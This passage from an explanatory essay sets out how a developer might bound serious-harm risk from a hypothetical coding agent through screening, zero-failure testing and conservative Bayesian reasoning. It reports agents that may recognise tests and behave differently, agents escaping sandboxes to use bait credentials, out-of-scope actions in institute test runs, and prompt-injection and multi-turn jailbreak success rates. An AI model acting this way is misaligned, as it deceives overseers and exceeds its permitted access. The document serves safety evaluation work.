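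Very large or irreversible harm also has to be treated differently, partly because an error in a rare-event estimate matters more when nobody would get a chance to correct it. The nuclear threshold of 1 in 10 million per year does not apply to events such as a ruptured reactor vessel, however rare analysts believe them to be. In a budget that counts serious harms, losing one customer's database and shutting down a national payment system each count as one. If an excluded condition could lead to harm on the scale of a payment system shutdown, the company needs a separate and much smaller budget for it.

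Rare conditions occur regularly when a system is heavily used. At a million sessions a day, a condition with an exposure of 1 in 10 million arises about 37 times a year. At that volume, the hypothetical budget of 2 serious harms per 100,000 sessions would allow 7,300 a year, and the reserve alone would allow 730. The screening rule doesn't account for volume, because the reserve and the products are both rates per session. Aviation avoids this problem by considering the whole life of every aeroplane of a type. A company can similarly add an annual limit and repeat the screening whenever use grows substantially.

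Other conditions undermine the evidence itself. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the agent recognised its tests and behaved well only for that reason. The tests would be misleading about either all the sessions or none of them, so it would be a mistake to enter 1 in 100 as the exposure. If the agent did recognise them, the in-scope harm rate would be wrong, and the screening rule takes that rate as given. Gaps in the records cause a similar problem. If sessions without logs are missing from the data, the company can't use the data to work out how common those sessions are.

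### Screening the hypothetical agent's conditions

The hypothetical company screens live write access and three other conditions. In a logging outage, the service that records the agent's commands is down. In a read-only fault, a storage problem prevents the agent from saving changes to its files. Planted instructions are commands an attacker has hidden in a file or web page for the agent to read, a technique called prompt injection.

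| Condition | Cautious exposure | Cautious conditional harm rate | Harms per million sessions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging outage | 1 in 10 million | Harm is certain | 0.1 | Set aside |
| Read-only fault | 5 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | Set aside |
| Live write access | 1 in 1,000 | Harm is certain | 1,000 | Test |
| Planted instructions | An attacker chooses it | Unknown | No meaningful value | Test |

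The logging outage and the read-only fault together use 0.6 harms per million sessions out of a reserve of 2 per million. This leaves 1.4 per million for all other conditions that pass, combined.

Live write access fails the screening by a wide margin. Even if serious harm occurs in 1 in 20 of these sessions, as in the example, rather than in all of them, that is 50 harms per million sessions, 25 times the whole reserve. To leave live write access out, the company would have to show that fewer than about 1 in 700 such sessions end in serious harm. Failing the screening does not by itself require the company to stop the deployment. When a nuclear risk assessment leaves out something important, the NRC allows a plant's owner to extend the assessment, change the proposed activity so that the omission no longer matters, or do a bounding analysis. The company could likewise test the agent with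 live access, calculate a bound, or remove the access.

Even if no planted instructions have appeared in its sessions so far, the company has to measure how often the agent obeys such instructions and what it does next. The number of past attacks is weak evidence of what will happen once someone finds an attack that works.

The register should record the few facts each pass depends on beside the figures. For the logging outage, the exposure figure must come from a source other than the logs, such as billing records, and neither the agent nor a user may have the ability to switch off the logging service. If a user could, they could use an outage to hide an attack, and the company would have to treat the outage like the planted instructions. The register must also include the expected number of sessions and the largest harm that could follow.

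### The dispute over the probabilities

Khlaaf rejects much of the reasoning behind such tables when it is applied to AI. Since software fails through design faults and not at random, she considers it technically infeasible to measure its safety through random failures, and she thinks doing so is a poor way to find those faults. Software engineers instead set a target for how reliable a safety function must be, and use more rigorous development methods for more demanding targets. On this view, a figure such as "harm in at most 1% of cases" is invented unless somebody can explain where it came from.

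Her argument also creates difficulties for the alternative of refusing to assign probabilities. She acknowledges that many of the methods that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not transfer to machine-learning models. A model's design determines how it learns, but not what it will learn. Refusing therefore doesn't give a developer another established way to decide which of a hundred conditions to test.

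Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A screening table is easy to misuse in this way, because lowering one uncertain figure by a factor of ten can turn a failure into a pass.

Defenders of screening can reply that with worst-case values, analysts don't have to invent most of the estimates. If the company assumes that harm is certain, nobody has to estimate how the agent behaves during a logging outage. Defenders can also point to qualitative rules for cases in which a number would be meaningless. The NRC lets analysts set aside hazards that are physically impossible at a site, such as an avalanche in a desert. The FAA accepts that nobody can determine the probability of the failures that matter in an aircraft evacuation, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, so it requires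 particular design features or reliability demonstrations for the equipment instead. A separate rule requires that a single brake failure no more than double the stopping distance, so nobody needs to estimate how often or in what circumstances the failure would occur.

The objection about design faults has a partial answer, because the circumstances that trigger a completely deterministic fault may still arise at a measurable rate. Whether the agent mishandles a storage failure depends on its design, but how often storage fails depends on disks and networks, and the company can look that up. This answer works for exposures that arise by accident, but not for conditional harm rates that depend on the agent's behaviour or for exposures that an adversary controls.

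The two passes in the table are therefore not equally secure. For the logging outage, the company could have underestimated the exposure by a factor of 15 and still stayed within the reserve. The pass for the read-only fault depends entirely on the 1% figure. If harm were certain, the fault would add 50 harms per million sessions, as much as live write access does at its actual rate. The company needs to support the 1% with a reason, for example that an agent unable to save changes has very few ways to do damage, and with evidence that those ways rarely succeed. Without that support, Khlaaf's criticism applies and the company should test the read-only fault too.

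Very small exposures can be just as hard to justify for natural events as for software. Fiely and colleagues estimate the frequency of solar flares larger than any on record from four centuries without one. They count the absence as half an event, which gives 0.5/400, or about 1 in 800 per year. They then multiply this by a conditional core damage probability of about 1 in a million and get roughly 1 in a billion per year. Only the 1 in 800 comes from the observational record, while the core damage probability comes from a model of how the plant would respond. The hypothetical company has no centuries of records for an agent that it updates every few months. If it has run only a million sessions, it cannot claim from experience alone that logging fails in 1 session in 10 million.

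## Calculating a bound on the risk from an excluded condition

A condition that fails screening needs a more careful figure than the one in the screening table. The table's cautious entry for live write access treats harm as certain. This makes it an upper bound, because the risk from a condition can never exceed its exposure, but at 100 serious harms per 100,000 sessions, it is fifty times the hypothetical company's budget.

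The company can tighten it by bounding either factor more closely.

| Exposure is at most | Conditional harm rate is at most | Serious harms per 100,000 sessions are at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 (harm is certain) | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 (harm is certain) | 1 |

Cutting exposure tenfold lowers the bound as much as cutting the harm rate tenfold. Exposure is usually easier to demonstrate, because the company can count sessions with write access in its logs, but it can learn the harm rate only by watching what the agent does with that access.

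Unlike an estimate, a bound also has to allow for chance variation in the sample. If the company finds 100 sessions with write access in a random sample of 100,000, its best estimate of the exposure is 1 in 1,000, but the upper bound with 95% confidence is about 118 in 100,000, or 1 in 850.

### Adding and multiplying probabilities

Screening adds up the risks from different conditions even if the conditions overlap. The general rule behind this, for any two events A and B, is:

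P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Leaving out the last term can only raise the result, so the sum is an upper bound. The same rule applies to the chance that a bound is wrong. If the bounds on exposure and harm rate each have a 5% chance of being wrong, there is at most a 10% chance that either is wrong, so the company can claim with 90% confidence that the risk is no higher than the product of the two bounds.

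Multiplication needs a justification. The correct formula is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The probability that a session meets the excluded condition (A) and results in harm (B) is P(A) times P(B given A). P(A) is the exposure, and P(B given A) is the harm rate among sessions in which the condition holds. Using P(B) in place of P(B given A) is a mistake unless A and B are independent. If we know nothing about how A and B are related, we can say only that P(A and B) is no greater than the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

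*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows how much can depend on this step. In its example, three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail at once. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

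Experiments have contradicted the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a reason why programs written by unconnected teams can still fail together more often than independence would predict, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, and each of two programs fails on its own random tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 1 in a million. Instead, both fail on 1 in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10), a hundred times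 as often.

The hypothetical company would face this problem if it added a monitor to block destructive commands. Suppose the monitor misses 1 in 50 of the harmful commands that testers plant. Multiplying this by the harm rate of 1 in 20 gives 1 in 1,000, but that figure holds only if the monitor misses the agent's own harmful commands just as rarely. The monitor may well make the same mistakes as the agent and let these commands through. Until the company measures how often the monitor misses them, it can't claim a conditional harm rate below 1 in 20.

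### Trials without a failure

The usual way to bound a harm rate is to run many trials and see no harm. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, p is roughly 3/n when n is large.

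| Harm rate to be ruled out | Trials without harm, 95% confidence | Trials without harm, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 |
| Above 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,600 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 46,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 460,000 |

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate is above the bound, more than 95% of tests of this length will include at least one harm. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the company knew before the test.

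The hypothetical company can accept the risk of live write access only if at most 1 in 100 sessions with that access end in serious harm. The company could try to show this with 299 test sessions in which the agent has write access to a realistic copy of a live system. If it tested randomly chosen ordinary sessions instead, it would need about 300,000 of them to get about 300 with write access.

The current agent would almost certainly fail the test. At a harm rate of 1 in 20, 299 sessions would produce about 15 serious harms on average, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1 in 4 million. The company would have to make the agent safer before a test could support the bound it needs. Even a test with no serious harms would leave no budget for other conditions.

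A single harm weakens a test's result but doesn't make the test useless. One harm in 299 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. A team that wants to allow for one harm and still show a bound of 1% has to plan 473 trials from the start. If the team repairs the fault, it can't simply carry on counting, because the repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make the system, so confidence in the repaired version has to come largely from a long run of trials after the repair.

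The formula also assumes that testers recognise every failure and that their trials are a random sample of real use. Both assumptions are hard to meet with a coding agent. A security hole that the agent leaves in a customer's software may do no damage for months, in which case the testers will count that session as harmless.

### How far testing can go

Many critical systems have requirements far beyond the end of this table. Butler and Finelli consider software that may fail with a probability of at most 1 in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers would wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

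Repairing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Using data from an earlier experiment, Butler and Finelli extrapolate that engineers would have to remove 23 faults from one program to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The exception is a system that receives inputs rarely but processes them quickly. If it receives one input a day in use but handles each in a tenth of a second, the test would take about 1.3 years.

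Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods, which treat a probability as a degree of belief and update it as evidence arrives. Take an observer who starts with no information about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will survive a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

With no other information, a system that has run without failure has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. An evaluator who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion such hours, unless they had strong reasons for confidence before the test began. After 300,000 sessions without serious harm, an observer with no other information should give an even chance that the next 300,000 will also be free of serious harm.

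Regulators have reasons for such demanding targets. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at 1 failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one failure in 30 years. That target does not seem excessively cautious for one critical system among many. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, though the standards writers recognise that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

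*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because that precision would require data on about 96 deaths.

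The number of miles needed depends on which drivers the cars are compared with and which harm is counted. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* quotes an estimate by the researcher Koopman that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. Showing that self-driving cars match them would take about 600 million miles without a death. Injuries are so much more common than deaths that a few million miles without one would be enough to show the cars match human drivers on injuries. A fleet of 5,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about three months, but a company normally has that many cars only after it has started selling rides.

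A coding agent is easier to test in this respect, because a company can run many copies at once. If each session takes an hour, 1,000 copies would finish 300,000 sessions in 12.5 days. It is harder to create 300,000 sessions as varied as the customers' work and check each one for harm. Unlimited computing power would not help with the most serious harms. For example, the sketch by Buhl and colleagues has a limit of 1 in 10 million per year. Each trial of a claim to meet that limit is a year of deployment, and a zero-failure test would need about 30 million such trials.

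### Doubt about the argument itself

When testing can't show that a system meets a target, people rely on an argument, which may be wrong. British regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s with the software for protecting the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount the case in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The original target was at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence that the software met it. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system offered a second line of protection, and the regulators accepted that figure.

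At one stage, some of those involved seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is justified. Suppose an assessor is 1 − x confident that the failure probability is at most y, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement is that the failure probability is exactly y if the assessor is right and 1 if the assessor is wrong. The expected probability of failure is then:

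(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With 99% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000, x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001, so the result is 0.010099, or about 1%. Almost all of this comes from the 1% doubt, so the result would still be 1% even if the assessor were 99% confident that the system never fails. To treat 1 in 1,000 as the true rate on this basis, an assessor would need 99.91% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000.

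The identity that Ord and colleagues use for flawed arguments gives the same formula if we assume the catastrophe is certain whenever the argument is flawed. Their example used a much lower probability of catastrophe in that case, so its result is an estimate of the risk, not an upper bound.

Ord and colleagues also offer evidence about how often arguments fail. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Retractions catch only serious and noticeable mistakes, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. They recommend asking separately whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct:

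P(argument is sound) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculations)

The model's probability is conditional on the theory because a bad theory makes a bad model more likely. For the hypothetical company, the theory might be that each session has a fixed chance of harm, and the model might be that test sessions resemble real ones. If the company is 99% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model given the theory, and 99.9% sure of the arithmetic, it can be only about 94% sure that all three are correct.

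Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated that the particle accelerator had a less than 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a form of matter able to destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which is more than a million times the reported risk.

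The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived bombardment by cosmic rays, but nobody would be alive to make the argument on a planet that had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years, and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. The case shows that experts can overlook a flaw in an important safety argument, and that an argument can be flawed without the system being dangerous. The worst-case formula accounts only for the first possibility.

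Some published probabilities are far smaller than any plausible estimate of the chance that the argument behind them is wrong, so they cannot be taken at face value. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks.

### Combining belief with trials

Conservative Bayesian inference considers every set of initial beliefs that fits what the assessor has stated and uses the one that gives the worst result, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. Assessors therefore don't have to describe their beliefs in detail, which few people can do well. The worst result improves quickly once there are some trials without failure.

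Bishop and colleagues applied the idea to n trials without failure. A system that always fails could not have passed even one of these, so the pessimist can no longer put the failure probability at 1. The worst belief now places the doubt x at some lower value z, which is small enough for the system to have passed the trials by luck but large enough to matter. Each possibility then counts in proportion to how likely it made the clean record:

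worst-case rate = [y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

The value of z is the one that makes the result largest. For an assessor who starts with 99% confidence in 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these figures.

| Trials without failure | Worst-case failure rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 101 |
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 |

On their own, 300 trials would support a bound of only 1 in 100. Combined with the assessor's initial 99% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, they support a rate of almost 1 in 10,000, because they nearly eliminate the possibility that the assessor was badly wrong. The trials add almost nothing to the initial claim itself, so the company still needs other evidence to justify that 99% confidence. The result is therefore consistent with the pessimism of Littlewood and Strigini, who ask where such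 strong initial beliefs could come from.

The worst-case rate never falls below y, however many trials succeed, unless the assessor also thinks there is some chance that the system has no faults. In one example by Bishop and colleagues, the assessor is 99% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 5 in 10,000, and that 99% includes a 90% belief that the system is perfect. After 1,000 trials without failure, the worst-case rate is 0.32 in 10,000. Believing that the system may be perfect is hardly credible for a language model, which everyone expects to make mistakes, but it may be reasonable for a short rule that blocks every connection to a live database.

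Multiplication is also easier to justify when a safeguard may be faultless, because the blocking rule either has a gap or does not, however difficult the session is. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of a gap, and a gap would lead to serious harm in 1 of 20 sessions with live write access, the expected conditional harm rate is 1 in 2,000. This figure averages over the company's uncertainty about whether a gap exists. There is a 99% chance that the rule prevents all the harm from live write access, and a 1% chance that all 5 harms per 100,000 sessions still occur. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) studies a related arrangement, in which one of two protective channels is "quasi-perfect".

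A company may also want to know its chance of going a whole year without a serious harm. Bishop and colleagues warn against calculating this chance from the worst-case rate for a single trial, because the beliefs that are most pessimistic about one trial may not be the most pessimistic about many. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) directly derive worst-case probabilities of future operation without failure.

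### Whether strong claims remain possible

Taken literally, the worst-case formula would rule out most strong safety claims. The hypothetical company would need at least 99.998% confidence that its argument is sound to stay within its budget of 2 in 100,000 on the argument alone. Few arguments about the behaviour of a language model deserve that much confidence. The worst case is also implausible, because a mistake in a safety argument does not make an agent cause serious harm in every session. Bishop and colleagues themselves consider the formula too conservative to be useful until there is evidence that the system has operated without failure.

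Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would also count against dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that doing so will cause a catastrophe. They reply that nobody has a plausible mechanism for this, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe, and the two risks cancel out. A company whose agent can delete a live database can't use that reply, because the way the agent could cause harm is obvious.

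A better response is to give several independent arguments for the same claim. In their safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, Giddings and Mangano argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate at once. They added that any that did not evaporate would have to shed their electric charge to be dangerous, which known physics suggests they could not do. Finally, they argued that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues considered the combination much stronger than any of its parts, but still thought the safety report needed further work.

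If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But if both arguments rely on the same tests, one bad test can undermine both, and the chance that both fail may be as high as 1%. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright) compares using several arguments to writing several versions of a program, which has the same weakness. In the RobotCorp case, an agent more capable than anyone had realised would weaken both the argument from its inability to scheme and the argument from code checks. Assessors who are unsure about independence can state how sure they are. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) derives bounds from an assessor's probability that the failures of two channels are "not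 worse than independence".

Developers can also point to their record with earlier systems, but this gives less support than they may expect. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer has no other information about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, the chance that the eleventh is unsafe is therefore 1/12, or about 8%. Even this figure assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones, but developers release new models because those models can do more.

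Real use is the strongest reply, because it can reveal flaws that no test would show. Suppose a tenth of an assessor's 1% doubt is that the agent recognises tests and behaves differently with customers. Further tests can't reduce this part of the doubt, so the worst-case rate stays at least about 1 in 1,000, fifty times the hypothetical budget. Customer sessions reduce the doubt quickly, since an agent that caused harm in every real session would be discovered almost immediately. But customers bear the risk while the company learns, and the company has to notice harms that appear late.

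Long use has shown that some complex systems are extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Barrett and colleagues cite aviation as an example of very high reliability, and expect that moving from everyday reliability to that level takes a "massive increase in rigour and evidence".

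An agent that changes every few months has little time to build such a record. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes earlier work on carrying evidence over when a system seems "no worse" in a new situation than in an old one. The hypothetical company could use this method to apply its experience with one version of the agent to the next. The company would first have to show that the new version is no worse, and a new ability to find credentials or work around obstacles would be a reason to doubt that.

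## Testing a condition the main evaluation left out

Live write access and planted instructions both failed the screening, so the hypothetical company has to test them. It can wait for each condition to appear in a sample of ordinary sessions, or create it on purpose. For live write access, creating the condition cuts the sessions needed to bound the harm rate at 1% from about 299,000 to 299.

Forcing a condition to occur in every test session reduces the number of sessions needed by a factor of 1/exposure, so the rarer the condition, the more sessions this saves. Forced tests don't show what the exposure is, so the company still has to measure it from its logs.

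The forced sessions also have to resemble the real ones. Customers don't grant live access at random, and may grant it mostly in emergencies or for systems too large to copy. Testers who add write access to a random set of coding tasks will learn what access does to those tasks, but the risk formula uses the harm rate in the sessions that actually have it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide to designing, running and reporting such tests, draws a related distinction. According to Business Standard, observational tests examine how a model behaves, and causal tests examine whether a particular change altered its behaviour. Adding access to random tasks is a causal test, and it is the right one for deciding whether to remove access from those tasks. For the risk estimate, testers should rebuild logged sessions that had write access.

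### Creating the condition safely

To test live write access, the testers can copy a customer's production system, replace the personal data, and simulate users who depend on the copy. Before each session, they check that no password in the copy works on the original. Afterwards, they compare the copy with its state before the session, because an agent's own summary is not a reliable record of what it deleted.

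Anthropic used a more elaborate setup in Siren, a test it published in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, each with a deliberate flaw that is easy to find. The agent gets a routine system administration task, and something that would help, such as a credential, is outside the sandbox. An agent that escapes enters a second sandbox with no connection to the real world, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

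The testers recorded separately whether the agent looked outside its sandbox, whether it used the bait, and whether it did so in a way that no reasonable reading of its task would allow. Anthropic's recent models looked outside fairly often but rarely misused what they found. The company says these rates do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in real use. They apply only to sandboxes with an obvious flaw and bait nearby, and a developer would still have to find out how many of its real sandboxes are like that.

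The outer sandbox is safe only if it is closed, and testers have been wrong about this before. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* sets a default for cyber evaluations: the only outside connection is to the model's API, the access keys stay outside the environment, and someone verifies the configuration before every evaluation. The hypothetical company needs the same check for its copied database, since a single working link to the original would let the test do real damage.

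### Relaxing one assumption at a time

Testers should first change one condition and leave the rest of the main evaluation as it was. If they change several at once and harm follows, they will know the combination is dangerous but not which part to fix.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, changed several conditions at once in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it gave the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out whether people could misuse the models for cyberattacks. The agents made 122 attempts at two of its challenges between 25 and 28 July, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports totals of seven models and 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. As far as the institute knows, nobody came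 to harm.

About 8% of runs included an unsanctioned action. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would give a misleading 16%, because one run can contain several actions. The 8% combines seven models and doesn't describe any of them, since 17 of the 19 actions came from runs of one model, Mythos 5. The totals also don't show which change in the test conditions led to the actions. Pinsent Masons reports that the institute listed five possible factors, including the disabled safeguards, the internet access, and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online. Relaxing all the restrictions at once made sense for measuring the most the models could do. To find the cause, testers would have to repeat the runs, changing back one factor each time.

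Many evaluations also leave out multi-turn conversations. In its November guidance, Anthropic warns that single-prompt tests miss harm that develops gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that people extract harmful information step by step, so a model may handle the first message well and the fifth badly. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for help finding a partner for a widowed relative but is actually preparing a romance scam. The company recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer. The tested model fails the whole conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate.

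This rule changes the unit of measurement as well as the condition. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, about 9.6% of five-reply conversations would fail (1 − 0.98⁵), even though the model behaved no worse at the end than at the start. Testers should also report the failure rate at each turn, to show whether the model becomes more likely to reply inappropriately as a conversation gets longer.

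A comparison by the technology company Cisco shows how much results can change when testers include longer conversations. Cisco tested 15 models with roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). For more than half of the models, the single-prompt and multi-turn success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% with several turns. Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single prompts on all three versions of Amazon's Nova, and one of them had the lowest multi-turn rate of any model, at about 8%.

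Adding messages after the same opening prompt cannot lower the chance that at least one reply is harmful. If the falls in success rate are not just noise, the two sets of attacks must have differed in something besides length, so Cisco's figures do not isolate the effect of a longer conversation. Cisco's comparison of two settings of Grok 4.1 Fast is cleaner. Turning on the model's reasoning mode roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, which was 88% without it.

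Once testers know the effect of each condition alone, they need to test the conditions together. For example, the scaffold that discards the user's ban on database changes late in a long session endangers the database only when the session is long and the agent has write access. A long session without write access can't damage the database, and in a short session with write access the agent still has the ban in its context, so neither test would reveal the danger.

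Five on-or-off conditions have 32 combinations, and 299 trials of each would take 9,568 sessions. The company can reduce this by starting with combinations in which one condition weakens a safeguard that matters under another, and those in which the conditions share a cause. For example, a customer's emergency may bring write access, a long session and a hurried reviewer together.

### Fixing the stopping rule beforehand

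Before the first test, the company should write down how many trials it will run, what counts as a serious harm, and which trials it may discard, such as those where the copied database failed to start. Otherwise the testers can keep running trials until they get a result they like, even if they don't mean to deceive anyone.

Suppose the true harm rate is exactly 1%, and the company will claim that the rate is below 1% if 299 tests produce no harm. It has a 5% chance of making this false claim. If a harm occurs, the testers might decide to continue to 473 tests and allow one harm. Either plan is valid if the testers choose it in advance, but an agent that gets both chances passes about 7.6% of the time. If the testers extend the series again, to 628 tests with two harms allowed, the agent passes about 9.3% of the time, while the company still reports 95% confidence.

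A team should stop early if a test starts to threaten something real. It then has to report the result as incomplete, not as if it had planned to run only that many tests. A team that wants to look at the results along the way can set a stricter standard for each look in advance, so that the chances of a false claim add up to no more than 5%.

### Results for the hypothetical agent

The company plans 600 tests with live write access and 149 attempts to plant instructions, and runs all of them.

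| | Live write access | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 600 | 149 |
| Serious harms or successful attacks | 30 | 0 |
| Observed rate | 5% | 0% |
| Upper limit, 95% confidence | About 6.7% | 2% |
| Exposure | 1 in 1,000 sessions | An attacker chooses it |

The limits are one-sided, and each has a 5% chance of being below the true rate. With an exposure of 1 in 1,000, write access adds 5 serious harms per 100,000 sessions at the observed rate and 6.7 at the upper limit. The deployment would exceed its total budget of 2 even at the corresponding lower limit of about 3.6%, which would add 3.6 harms per 100,000 sessions.

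A hundred tests with five harms would have been enough to rule out a harm rate below 1%, but the larger sample helps the company plan a remedy. After in-scope harm, the company has 1 in 100,000 left in its budget. Using the upper limit of 6.7%, it has to bring the exposure below about 1 session in 6,700. With five harms in 100 tests, the upper limit would have been about 10% and the target about 1 in 10,000, so customers would have had to give up more access.

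The 5% also depends on which tasks the testers chose. Suppose half of the 600 tests were urgent repairs, of which 24 (8%) ended in harm, and half were routine changes, of which 6 (2%) did. If repairs make up three quarters of the real sessions with write access, the correct average is 6.5%. If they make up one quarter, it is 3.5%. Wiesbrock objects for this reason to combinatorial testing, which covers many combinations of features with few tests but ignores how often each combination occurs. He proposes a statistical model of the operating conditions instead. Testers specify how common each feature is and how the features depend on each other, and an algorithm calculates how often each combination occurs. They can then draw representative cases from the model and calculate in advance how many they need.

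Weighting by frequency doesn't work for planted instructions, because an attacker has no reason to choose typical ones. The 2% limit holds for attackers whose skill, time and knowledge of the agent are similar to the testers'. If the 149 attempts were variations on one trick, the company has learned little about any other trick. An attacker can also try repeatedly. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, and could then reuse whatever worked.

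The company can't show by testing alone that serious harms from planted instructions will stay within its budget. If it sets the exposure to 1, a rate of 2% allows 2,000 successful attacks per 100,000 sessions, a thousand times the budget for serious harms. Not every successful attack does serious harm, but the company hasn't measured how many do. Bringing the limit down to 2 in 100,000 would take about 150,000 attempts without a success, and the result would still apply only to attackers like the testers. The 149 attempts are useful for finding weaknesses and comparing versions of the agent. To keep within the budget, the company has to limit what a deceived agent could do.

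The company's report should give the conditional rate, the exposure and their product. A customer who gives the agent write access in every session faces a harm rate of 5%, and the combined figure of 5 in 100,000 would badly mislead that customer. The two numbers also go out of date for different reasons, since a new model changes the conditional rate and new customers change the exposure. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading a safety evaluation like a scientific experiment, by asking what the evaluators measured and which claims that supports. Here the evaluators measured how one version of the agent behaved in a copied system. The results support a claim about live systems to the extent that the copy and the tasks resemble real ones.

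### Estimating outcomes too rare to observe

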